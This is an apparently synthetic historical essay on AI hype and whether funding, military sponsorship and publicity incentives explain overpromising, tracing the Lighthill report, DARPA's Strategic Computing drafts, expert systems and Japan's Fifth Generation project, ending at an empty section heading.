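# Funding and publicity incentives as an explanation of AI hype, past and present

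## What was promised, and three questions about incentives

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. A workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956. Since then its researchers and sponsors have at least twice promised far more than they delivered, first in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. Historians and the researchers themselves disagree about why. One account, the incentive explanation, is that grants, sales and press attention rewarded large promises. Another is that the people who made the promises believed them and misjudged the difficulty. Both could be true without anybody lying, since people can come to believe what benefits them, and sponsors and reporters can pick out the most hopeful speakers.

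The disagreement also matters today, because executives of AI companies and their investors make large claims and gain if other people believe them. Some of these claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, but later funding was mostly military. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historical column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, follows this funding from Air Force and Navy support in the 1950s to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also trace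 most federal support for AI to DARPA and other defence units.

Researchers promised general intelligence in much of what they predicted. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by about 1978. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

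Researchers produced ingenious programs for small, tidy problems. Some played chess and draughts, others proved theorems in logic, and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU answered typed English questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Winograd later said that the famous SHRDLU dialogue had followed a careful script and that the program never worked reliably, even in its block world. Machine translation did worse. In 1966 an official American panel reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government stopped funding the work.

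Later writers have made the period sound more extravagant than it was. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and histories have repeated the line. Minsky denied having said it. A 1972 survey is a better guide to ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The best-known forecasters were therefore more hopeful than most of their colleagues, and anyone who judges the whole field by their quotations will overstate how wrong it was.

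### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In Britain the reckoning came through a single report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked him for an outsider's view. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and Edinburgh, the country's leading centre, was pressing for an expensive American computer. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) relates that by the early 1970s the council worried that British researchers were not delivering the results they had promised. Lighthill's job was brief, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in his papers an expenses estimate for thirty-nine days' work at £12.60 a day.

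The council published Lighthill's survey, with comments by four other scientists, in what is usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field by purpose. Some researchers wanted to automate particular tasks in industry, war or science. Others used computers to model the brain and nervous system. A third group built "robots", Lighthill's term for devices and programs that imitated human abilities without doing any useful job. This group's work was supposed to contribute to the other two lines of research and hold the field together. Lighthill judged that automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, but fewer than people had hoped. Robot-building had produced so little that Lighthill doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

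Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very fast as a problem gets larger. If a program has 30 options at each step, there are 27,000 possible sequences after three steps and 729 million after six. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail completely on a real one, and a faster computer helps very little.

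Lighthill also wrote that public claims about the field had gone further than most of its workers expected, and that the failure of those claims had embarrassed them. In 1972, "able and respected scientists" were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. These letters are interesting evidence because they were not written for newspapers, although they were addressed to a man who was advising a funder.

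John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, how problem-solving works in general, whether in a brain or a machine. McCarthy partly conceded the point about failed forecasts. He wrote that some colleagues had invented a general scheme for representing knowledge, believed that any problem would fit into it, and published predictions with dates. He wished they would state their hopes "in a more guarded form".

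Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. The report's independence is still disputed. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. According to the ACM column, the council went further and commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. On either account, the council had views of its own before Lighthill, an outsider, began work.

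Many histories date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations of AI, from about this time. It is not clear that the 1970s qualify. In 1973 the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, but the rule applied to every science, and Congress was acting on worries during the Vietnam War about military power over universities. Meanwhile, membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest, not funding, and a few elite laboratories may have lost a great deal of money while the field grew. Still, broken promises were only one cause of the cuts of the 1970s.

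### Expert systems and the collapse after 1987

The revival came from expert systems, a more modest idea. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from specialists to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing blood infections or working out the structure of a chemical compound. The builders interviewed the specialists, wrote the specialists' knowledge down as a few hundred if-then rules, tested the program on sample cases and corrected the rules when it made mistakes.

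Companies, private investors and governments all paid. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation computer project in 1981. The United States responded with programmes that included DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain and the European Community started programmes too. The promises were mostly about specific products: software that would do the work of scarce and costly experts, and military systems such as self-driving vehicles. Exceptions included the Cyc project, which set out to give a computer everyday common sense. But in a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and none of them had much to do with expert systems. A failed sales pitch from 1985 therefore involved a different claim from a failed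 forecast from 1965, and it is weak evidence about whether people can predict AGI.

Some of the products worked. The most famous, R1, also called XCON, turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into specifications for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Other buyers found that they had to hire new experts to update the rules in software that was meant to replace experts. DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, and few firms could afford that many. The programs also gave unreliable answers to questions near the limits of their rules, and they could not learn. At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle project. The market for expert-system software shrank, and cheaper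 general-purpose machines replaced the special computers that several firms had built for AI.

Some insiders had seen the danger. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the vehicles failed to drive, the Japanese project went nowhere, the start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. McDermott thought it unlikely, but much of it had happened by the end of the decade.

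### Hype, error and interest

Four words need fixed meanings before anyone can argue about causes.

Hype is a public claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence available at the time, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. A clear example is the 1970 *Life* article in which a journalist claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, and the researchers were furious.

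A sincere error is a false prediction that the speaker believed when making it. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, told the 1984 panel that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the work could be done in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the panel. "I haven't done them." The story relies on Schank's memory, but it suggests that his prediction was sincere, because he made it to a friend who had no grant to give.

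A strategic misstatement is a claim that a speaker makes to gain something, but does not believe or believes less firmly than stated. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) repeats the roboticist Hans Moravec's recollection of researchers whose first proposals to ARPA had been far too optimistic. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. This was strategic misstatement if they knew by then that the work was going badly, but not if they had talked themselves into believing the new promise. Moravec's account is not enough to tell which was true.

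An interested party is someone who gains money, power or standing if others believe a claim. Donald Michie was one when the council invited comments on Lighthill's survey. He defended the work at Edinburgh and asked for more money for computers. Being an interested party does not make someone insincere or wrong.

### Three separate questions

People often argue that AI hype is untrue because those behind it were after money. To get from that motive to that conclusion, they would have to answer three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

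Did incentives cause the past overpromising? The answer depends on what the same people would have said if they had had nothing to gain or lose. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His testimony is evidence that money mattered, but showing that a speaker had a motive does not show that it caused the overpromising, since almost everyone who does research needs money, including the people whose forecasts come out right. Private letters, bets and the dates on which people changed their minds are better evidence.

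Whether similar incentives shape claims now is a separate question, because both the funding and the speakers have changed. The sums are much larger. Senator cites an estimate of more than $252 billion in corporate investment in AI for 2024. The people making the claims are now more often company executives than professors with a defence contract. The present resembles the 1980s in who pays and the 1960s in its talk of general intelligence, so conclusions about either era can't simply be applied to it. Showing that an executive would profit from an exaggeration also doesn't show that the executive has exaggerated.

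The remaining question is how much less a listener should believe a claim because of who makes it. Even if money inflated the old promises and inflates the new ones, any particular claim may still be true. DEC had a strong incentive to advertise its savings from XCON, but the system worked and had cut months from delivery times. The hype came when others took DEC's result as a sign of what any company could expect.

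The history of databases is a larger example of the same point. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes that both began as bold ideas that many experts doubted, and that both were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Database sellers had as much to gain from optimism as expert-system sellers did. Yet databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Someone who in 1980 dismissed every claim made by people who stood to gain from it would have been right about expert systems but badly wrong about databases.

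Ignoring a statement is also different from believing its opposite. If a chief executive would announce a breakthrough whether or not there had been one, the announcement is not evidence either way, and a listener should rely on the other evidence, which may make a breakthrough likely or unlikely. To treat the announcement as evidence against the breakthrough, the listener would need a reason to think that executives are more likely to make such announcements when there has been no breakthrough.

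It is also hard to know whose claims to discount. Two speakers on the 1984 panel had commercial interests in AI or close to it. Schank had just started an educational software company, and John McDermott, who designed XCON, also founded an AI firm. Schank warned that big companies would be disappointed and would turn the government against the field. McDermott argued that disappointed customers would become better informed and would not cause research money to disappear. Knowing that both had money at stake would not have helped the audience decide which to believe. People without such a stake make mistakes too. Lighthill, who had no AI laboratory to keep open, wrote in 1972 that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but computers now do it routinely.

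## How military funding shaped promises in the United States

The best evidence that funding inflated promises about AI comes from the United States, where researchers relied on a few defence budgets for about three decades. According to the historical column in Communications of the ACM, they depended on this money because most early work took place in a handful of well-connected laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and for the first few decades produced almost nothing that a company would buy. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s. To continue their work, AI researchers had to persuade a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was near.

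### Early appeals to sponsors and the press

The first sponsor was civilian. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold the Dartmouth workshop. Their proposal introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", which Communications of the ACM calls a brand "invented to win funding". The four men also wrote that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The foundation gave them $7,500. McCarthy later said the name was meant to separate the new field from cybernetics, an older study of control and communication in animals and machines. The name could have served both purposes. The proposal is evidence that the founders presented their work attractively, but not that they claimed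 anything they doubted.

The US Navy paid for the perceptron, a simple network of simulated neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed to learn from examples. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters an early version, a program on a large IBM computer that learned, after about fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt suggested that perceptrons might explore other planets. These claims were plainly hype, since the card test supported none of them. The Navy, Rosenblatt and the newspaper all stood to gain from a striking story, so the incentive explanation fits, but the episode doesn't show how much of the hype Rosenblatt believed.

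Moravec, who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, and Winston at MIT both recalled promises that grew from one grant to the next. Grant renewals help explain why, because they invite the sponsor to compare the new proposal with the old one. If researchers have fallen short and now promise less, the sponsor may decide that the first grant was a mistake, and a rival who still promises more will look better. One over-optimistic proposal can therefore set a minimum for what later ones promise, even after the researchers have learned how hard the problem is.

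This testimony carries weight because both men came from laboratories that received much of ARPA's AI money and were admitting something that reflected badly on their own field. But they were speaking from memory, and nobody can check how much the promises grew without the proposals.

### Congress asks for military results

ARPA did not always press researchers for promises. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's drive for machine intelligence, Roland and Shiman (2002) quote Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, who recalled that in the 1960s his laboratory told ARPA only in general terms what it planned, received the money and then did what it thought right. This fits poorly with the incentive explanation, because Minsky made his "within a generation" forecast in 1967, when the best-funded researchers hardly had to justify themselves. A defender could reply that forecasts like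 Minsky's gave the field the reputation that made the money so easy to get.

The easy terms ended with the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed during the Vietnam War. Mike Mansfield, a senator from Montana, wanted the Defense Department to leave basic research to civilian agencies. According to Roland and Shiman, he attached a ban on military funding of such research to the Defense Appropriation Act of 1970. (Communications of the ACM dates the restriction to 1973.) Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

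Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office at the time, said that the amendment changed what the office told Congress about AI. Its submissions were "written so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". Roberts was acknowledging that the need for money altered the office's claims, though he described a change of emphasis and not a lie. Even so, a member of Congress who read the submissions would probably have expected more practical results than the researchers had in mind.

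George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked six questions of every proposal, including how the researchers would measure success and what milestones they would meet. When a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people and ask nothing, he refused and said they wanted a "cashier's booth" in the Pentagon. Applied work grew from about 40% of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to 58% in 1980. Heilmeier meant his questions to stop vague promises, but they also favoured researchers who were willing to name a product and a date.

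The first well-known programme to lose support was Speech Understanding Research. Roberts started it in 1970 as a five-year effort to make computers understand spoken sentences, on the advice of a study group that Newell chaired. Newell's own university then did the largest share of the work and built two systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Roland and Shiman write that after five years no machine could understand speech in anything like real time, and Heilmeier cancelled the planned follow-on programme.

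The researchers could reasonably answer that Harpy had met the study group's written target. It handled about 1,000 words with few enough errors, although the target assumed a much faster computer than the laboratory had. But it worked only on sentences that followed a restricted grammar, and nobody could have used it to give orders in the field. Heilmeier wanted something useful and the researchers had aimed at numerical targets, so each side could honestly say it had kept the bargain. Some of the "broken promises" of the period may have been disagreements of this kind.

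### Three versions of one plan

Strategic Computing was DARPA's attempt to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. It cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. Its managers wrote several versions of the plan before they took it to Congress, and Roland and Shiman compared them.

In 1981 Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, suggested a large new programme to Robert Cooper, the agency's new director. Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, believed that tight budgets had held back computer research in the 1970s and that chips, computers with many processors and AI were all close to major advances. Cooper had come from NASA and the satellite business, and he wanted research to reach industry and the armed forces sooner.

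Kahn's first draft, of September 1982, was mostly a plan for supporting research. He sorted possible AI projects into three groups by how close to ready he thought they were, and he hoped eventually to combine them into software that could serve many purposes. He listed some military uses, such as a pilot's assistant and the interpretation of photographs, but expected only one or two to get far within six years. He argued that the money was needed to compete with Japan.

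Kahn wanted to build up what he called the "technology base", meaning general research from which many applications could follow. Cooper liked the idea but doubted that he could sell it in that form. He tried it out in private on members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but told him that he would need a clear and hard-hitting case to get several hundred million new dollars. The phrase "technology base" meant little to people outside computing. Cooper thought they would ask what the research would let a commander do, by what date, and how they could tell along the way whether the work was on course.

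Kahn objected that nobody could know this in advance. He compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find, since they would not have needed to make the trip if they had known.

Kahn made concessions in the second draft, of May 1983. He promised three military applications, though mainly for the second phase of a longer programme, and he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival. He also set targets for signal processors to go from at most 50 million operations a second in 1983 to a billion in 1986 and a trillion in 1990. Speech systems were to understand 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a place as noisy as a cockpit. Kahn put dates on many of the hardware targets but not on those for AI.

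Cooper still thought the draft focused too much on advancing computing and too little on its military uses. When Kahn went into hospital for planned surgery that September, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, to turn the draft into something he could sell. She took a small team to a contractor's offices outside Washington and rewrote it. The new version started with applications, one for each of the main armed services, and these determined what research DARPA would need.

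| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and cost | Six years, $648 million to $730 million | Ten years, with $689 million for the first phase | Ten years, with about $600 million for the first phase |
| Military applications | Seven possibilities, of which one or two might mature | Pilot's assistant, battle management, underwater vehicle | Pilot's associate, battle management, land vehicle |
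| Timing | The order in which to start AI projects | Dates for much of the hardware, none for the AI targets | Timelines for every part of the programme, from 1984 to 1993 |

Kahn came back to a document that he found "punchy" and "inflammatory". It still had no timelines, and Conway lacked the expertise to write them. Under pressure from Cooper, Kahn agreed to provide them if the report named no author. Roland and Shiman think he was too embarrassed to claim the report and too jealous to let Conway have the credit. If they are right about the embarrassment, Kahn, who had conceived the programme, did not want his name on the promises DARPA was about to make for it, though hurt pride alone could also explain his demand for anonymity.

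For the timelines, Kahn consulted specialists around the country, most of whom DARPA regularly paid for research. He asked them where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding, and told them to stress the possibilities without promising the impossible. DARPA then combined their answers. This method encouraged optimistic forecasts even from honest specialists, because they were describing what might happen if things went well, and some of them would receive the money if Congress liked the answers. Conway's team warned that the charts were not a fixed schedule, but a member of Congress could easily have read them as one.

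In at least one case the sponsor pushed for a more ambitious schedule than the researchers thought realistic. Clinton Kelly, who was responsible for the land vehicle, asked computer vision specialists what milestones were realistic. He thought their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The specialists objected strongly, and Kelly settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too difficult. This was not simply salesmanship, because Kelly thought demanding targets would make the vision researchers work faster.

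### Selling the plan

DARPA's managers changed their pitch for each audience. They talked to computer scientists mainly about new research money, to the armed forces about applications, and to Congress about Japan as well. President Reagan signed the law approving the programme on 8 December 1983, less than six weeks after the date on the final plan.

Many computer scientists doubted the claims but welcomed the funds. Roland and Shiman found that commentators in the field seemed to regard the exaggeration as DARPA's problem, not theirs. One participant at a 1985 conference said the programme was "already a success. We've got the money." Roland and Shiman write, "The bigger the price tag, the more exaggerated the hype." They see the same pattern in other costly government projects, such as civil nuclear power and the space shuttle.

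The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the plan's military uses and mostly approved. Two members of the panel dissented: Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the defence research organisation Mitre. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA assumed. Brooks wrote that the plan stressed "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Their dissent shows that a well-informed person could see the problem without hindsight. It had little effect because the board reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme.

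### What the vehicle needed and what DARPA got

The land vehicle was the most ambitious of the three applications. DARPA wanted it to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choose its own route, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second, so the vehicle needed about three times as many rules and 70 to 140 times the speed.

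Vision required a much bigger increase, of between 250 and 3,300 times. The planners thought the vehicle would have to carry out 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second to interpret its camera images, and ordinary computers of the day could carry out 30 million to 40 million. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a kilometre of fairly straight paved road at about 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country along a route it had worked out from a digital map. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, reached 20, and steered around plastic dustbins at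 up to 8. These were real advances, but they were far short of 60 kilometres an hour across country.

The main difficulty was getting the software to see the road. Shadows, patches in the asphalt, mud from other vehicles and the low autumn sun all confused it. The engineers had hoped to use one method for following roads, but they needed different ones for flat ground, hills and bends. Faster computers would have helped with some of these problems, but the engineers did not yet know what to program them to do.

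In this case, the need to impress sponsors distorted the research as well as the claims about it. DARPA had added the May 1985 demonstration to the original schedule, and Roland and Shiman suggest it may have done so to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Kelly issued press releases and invited reporters to watch. Martin Marietta could not risk a public failure, so its engineers bought proven components and wrote software for the next test course. They had little time to try the new methods that DARPA was paying universities to invent. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The army, which was supposed to use it, had never shown much interest.

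Other parts of the programme did better. A planning system for the navy's Pacific Fleet took ninety minutes to do work that had taken the staff about fifteen hours. According to Roland and Shiman, research on speech and ordinary written language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. A later application, which planned the loading of military transport, was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that some people said it had repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

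The Pilot's Associate had a more mixed history. According to the Good Science Project, a nonprofit that studies how governments fund research, a prototype passed its first big test in March 1988. In a flight simulation, it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, but its developers were not behind schedule, because they had planned to move it to faster computers in about 1990. The air force liked the results, but the project was never finished.

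The Good Science Project also concludes that computing power grew about as fast as the planners had hoped. If so, the same people, with the same reasons to exaggerate, made good forecasts about hardware and bad ones about vision, probably because they knew more about hardware. Engineers had watched chips improve for two decades, but nobody had yet built a machine that could reliably recognise a road.

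DARPA never gave a public account of the failures. In the late 1980s its managers redirected the money to "high performance computing", which meant fast machines for scientific calculation, and stopped talking about machine intelligence. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not ask for an explanation. Roland and Shiman suspect that the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", although they think it spent its money at least as well as most government research. DARPA had been rewarded at the start for making a large promise, and it faced almost no penalty for missing it.

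### Testing the incentive explanation

Kahn's hopes for AI changed little between 1982 and 1983. The main change was in the audience for Strategic Computing, and as the plan moved from DARPA towards Congress, its drafts acquired dates, milestones and military machines. This is good evidence that seeking money led to the most specific promises, including the vehicle that DARPA failed to deliver. The drafts come unusually close to showing what the same people would have said with nothing to gain, but even the first was a request for money, and Kahn's office stood to grow if Cooper accepted it.

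The drafts give much less support to the idea that DARPA sold something its managers did not believe in. Kahn expected great things of AI before anyone asked him to persuade Congress. Cooper disagreed with him about how to sell the programme, but agreed about the goals and the urgency, and thought the research would lead to important military applications.

Cooper's belief in Strategic Computing needs some checking, because he sometimes argued in public for things he doubted. He thought Japan's computer project was less dangerous than he led Congress to believe. He also defended President Reagan's missile-defence plan before a Senate committee, although he did not expect it to work. Both cases come close to strategic misstatement. But Roland and Shiman describe him as a believer in Strategic Computing, and he spent much of his four years at DARPA on it.

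This part of the case relies heavily on one book, and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of expert systems, has said that its authors had an agenda. They had certainly quarreled with DARPA, which commissioned the history, argued with them over who would control the findings, never gave them full access to its records and finally withdrew its support. Feigenbaum had his own interests, since he sat on the board and held a significant block of the stock of IntelliCorp, an expert-systems company that won a Strategic Computing contract worth almost $1.3 million. A resentful historian might choose unflattering stories or guess unkindly at motives, and the remark about Kahn's embarrassment could be an example. The drafts are much harder to slant, because another historian can check their dates, costs and targets.

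Dependence on sponsors can explain why researchers made big promises, but not why the promises about computer graphics were fulfilled and the ones about AI were not. ARPA also paid for early graphics and networks, often on the same informal terms, and people made large claims for those too. According to Communications of the ACM, over-optimistic predictions from the same period about graphics and communication by computer eventually came true, and progress then went beyond them. The difficulty of AI, along with researchers' failure to see it, better explains the different outcomes.

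The ACM's special interest group on AI grew during the 1970s, which is evidence against the familiar story that AI researchers ruined their field by promising too much. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the group grew faster than the ACM as a whole, which expanded by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to it. People from the famous laboratories that DARPA's cuts hurt most were the most likely to write memoirs and give major speeches, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field. Researchers would have had a strong reason to be careful if overpromising had reliably led to ruin, but most of them did not experience that in the 1970s. The column uses the term "AI winter" only for the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems had collapsed.

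## The Fifth Generation project and the expert-systems market

Governments that feared competition from Japan and companies that hoped to use or sell expert systems funded the AI boom of the 1980s. Both heard large claims about AI from people who stood to gain from that funding.

### What Japan planned and what it built

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer that could store a lot of knowledge and reason from it. The planners chose Prolog, a European programming language in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Most computers of the time carried out one step at a time, but the new machines would have hundreds of processors working in parallel so that they could draw many conclusions at once. A new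 institute did the research under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory.

Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that the Fifth Generation project was basic research, with no commercial products planned. One major goal was to make computers easier to use in Japanese. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, saw the plan early. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) that the planners added parallel computing to win agreement in Japan for such a large expense. They avoided LISP, the usual language of American AI, because critics had called the Japanese imitators. If he was right, the need to win support shaped Japan's plan as well as America's.

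Some of the hype also came from Japan. Tohru Moto-oka, a Tokyo professor and the project's nominal head, promised that the new computers would take over physical labour and that "distortions in values will be eliminated". The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted this with alarm in The New York Review of Books.

The original Fifth Generation project cost a little over $400 million. Published figures range from $400 million to $1 billion, mainly because some are for planned cost and others for actual spending. Feigenbaum recalled a planned cost of about $1 billion, and Garvey's figure of $500 million is based on a 1981 Japanese planning report. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts actual spending between 1982 and 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by a Japanese computing society, also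 gives about ¥54 billion. The magazine Tokyo Weekender gives ¥57 billion, but its total runs to 1994. The project employed around 100 young engineers, and according to Tokyo Weekender its budget never exceeded 1% of the Japanese electronics industry's annual spending on research and development.

MITI set demanding targets for the last phase. Tech Monitor reported that the ministry would spend about $240 million between 1989 and 1992 on a prototype with 1,000 processors, which would interpret human speech and run 500 times as fast as the best conventional mainframes. The engineers built five models of a "parallel inference machine", including one with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. However, a New York Times story of June 1992, reproduced by San José State University, reported that the project had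 missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Both judgements can be right, since a machine can be very fast at logical inference and still be of little use to companies. Fuchi remarked that critics had once called the project "too reckless" and now complained that it had failed to reach "such grand goals".

### Japan as an argument for funding

*The Fifth Generation*, published in 1983 by Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, presented Japan's project to American readers as a threat. It argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, meant to dominate the knowledge industry and through it the world economy. It warned that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The book called for a large American project in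 reply and said that national defence required it. The magazine Compute! (1983) described the book as "a call to arms".

Garvey argues that this alarm persuaded sponsors, as promises had in the 1960s. By promising too much, AI researchers had given sponsors reason to distrust new promises, but a sponsor who doubted American researchers could still fear that the Japanese would succeed. Garvey also notes that Feigenbaum praised the project in an invited speech in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration, then came home and toured computer science departments to warn about it. He could have both admired the plan and feared it. He paid for the tour himself, which suggests that he took the danger seriously.

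Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he meant the book to reach senators and officials who would have to fund AI, among others. It sold about 500,000 copies, counting unauthorised translations, and Senator Jeff Bingaman visited him to ask whether the United States was falling behind. He believed the book "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing. He was recalling his own success more than twenty years later, so he may have exaggerated it. But Roland and Shiman, whose history of the programme he distrusts, also found that the argument about Japan did more than any other to sell the programme in Congress, and that much of the alarm there came from the book. Other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little".

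Some of the pressure came from Congress, which funded DARPA. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended spending substantially more.

Cooper did not believe in the Japanese threat. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation, to overcome their language barrier, and had chosen the wrong technical path. He, Kahn and others went to Japan and concluded that Japan was far behind the United States. Yet he used the threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument.

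Cooper's admission makes this an unusually clear case of strategic misstatement, though about Japan rather than AI. Others who made the same argument seem to have believed it. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, was so worried by the Japanese plan that he wrote to the presidents of American computer companies.

In his first draft of the DARPA plan, in September 1982, Kahn wrote that Japan intended to spend five times as much as the United States on AI-based technology. The claim had some basis, since DARPA's main AI programme then received about $14 million a year and Japan planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million a year, though that included hardware. Japan ultimately spent about $38 million a year, while Strategic Computing alone cost about $100 million.

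The dates count against part of Garvey's argument. Kahn was already using Japan to justify his budget before the book came out. Early in 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings, American computer companies met to plan the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint research company that Garvey presents as a response to the book. The book can only have strengthened an existing alarm, and Feigenbaum himself said he could not take credit for all of it.

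It is also too strong to say that the threat replaced the promise. Congress had no reason to fear that Japan would build reasoning machines unless such machines were possible, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck worked hard to persuade readers that they were. They described mechanical doctors, robot companions for old people and a newspaper that learned its reader's tastes. Expert systems also gave the field working examples, which it had lacked in the 1960s. The fear of Japan added urgency to a promise that had recently become more believable. (Critics make a similar charge about warnings of danger from AI companies today, but those concern the technology itself and not a foreign rival.)

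Europe also spent heavily in this rivalry. Garvey puts Britain's Alvey programme at $500 million and the European Community's programme, ESPRIT, at $1.5 billion over five years. Together with Strategic Computing, the total was $3 billion, about seven times the cost of the Fifth Generation project, although these programmes also funded much computing research outside AI. Garvey describes an arms race in which DARPA's budget inspired ESPRIT. But his source for ESPRIT's cost dates from November 1983, a month before Congress approved Strategic Computing, so that figure could not have been a response to the approved American budget.

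### Weizenbaum's reply

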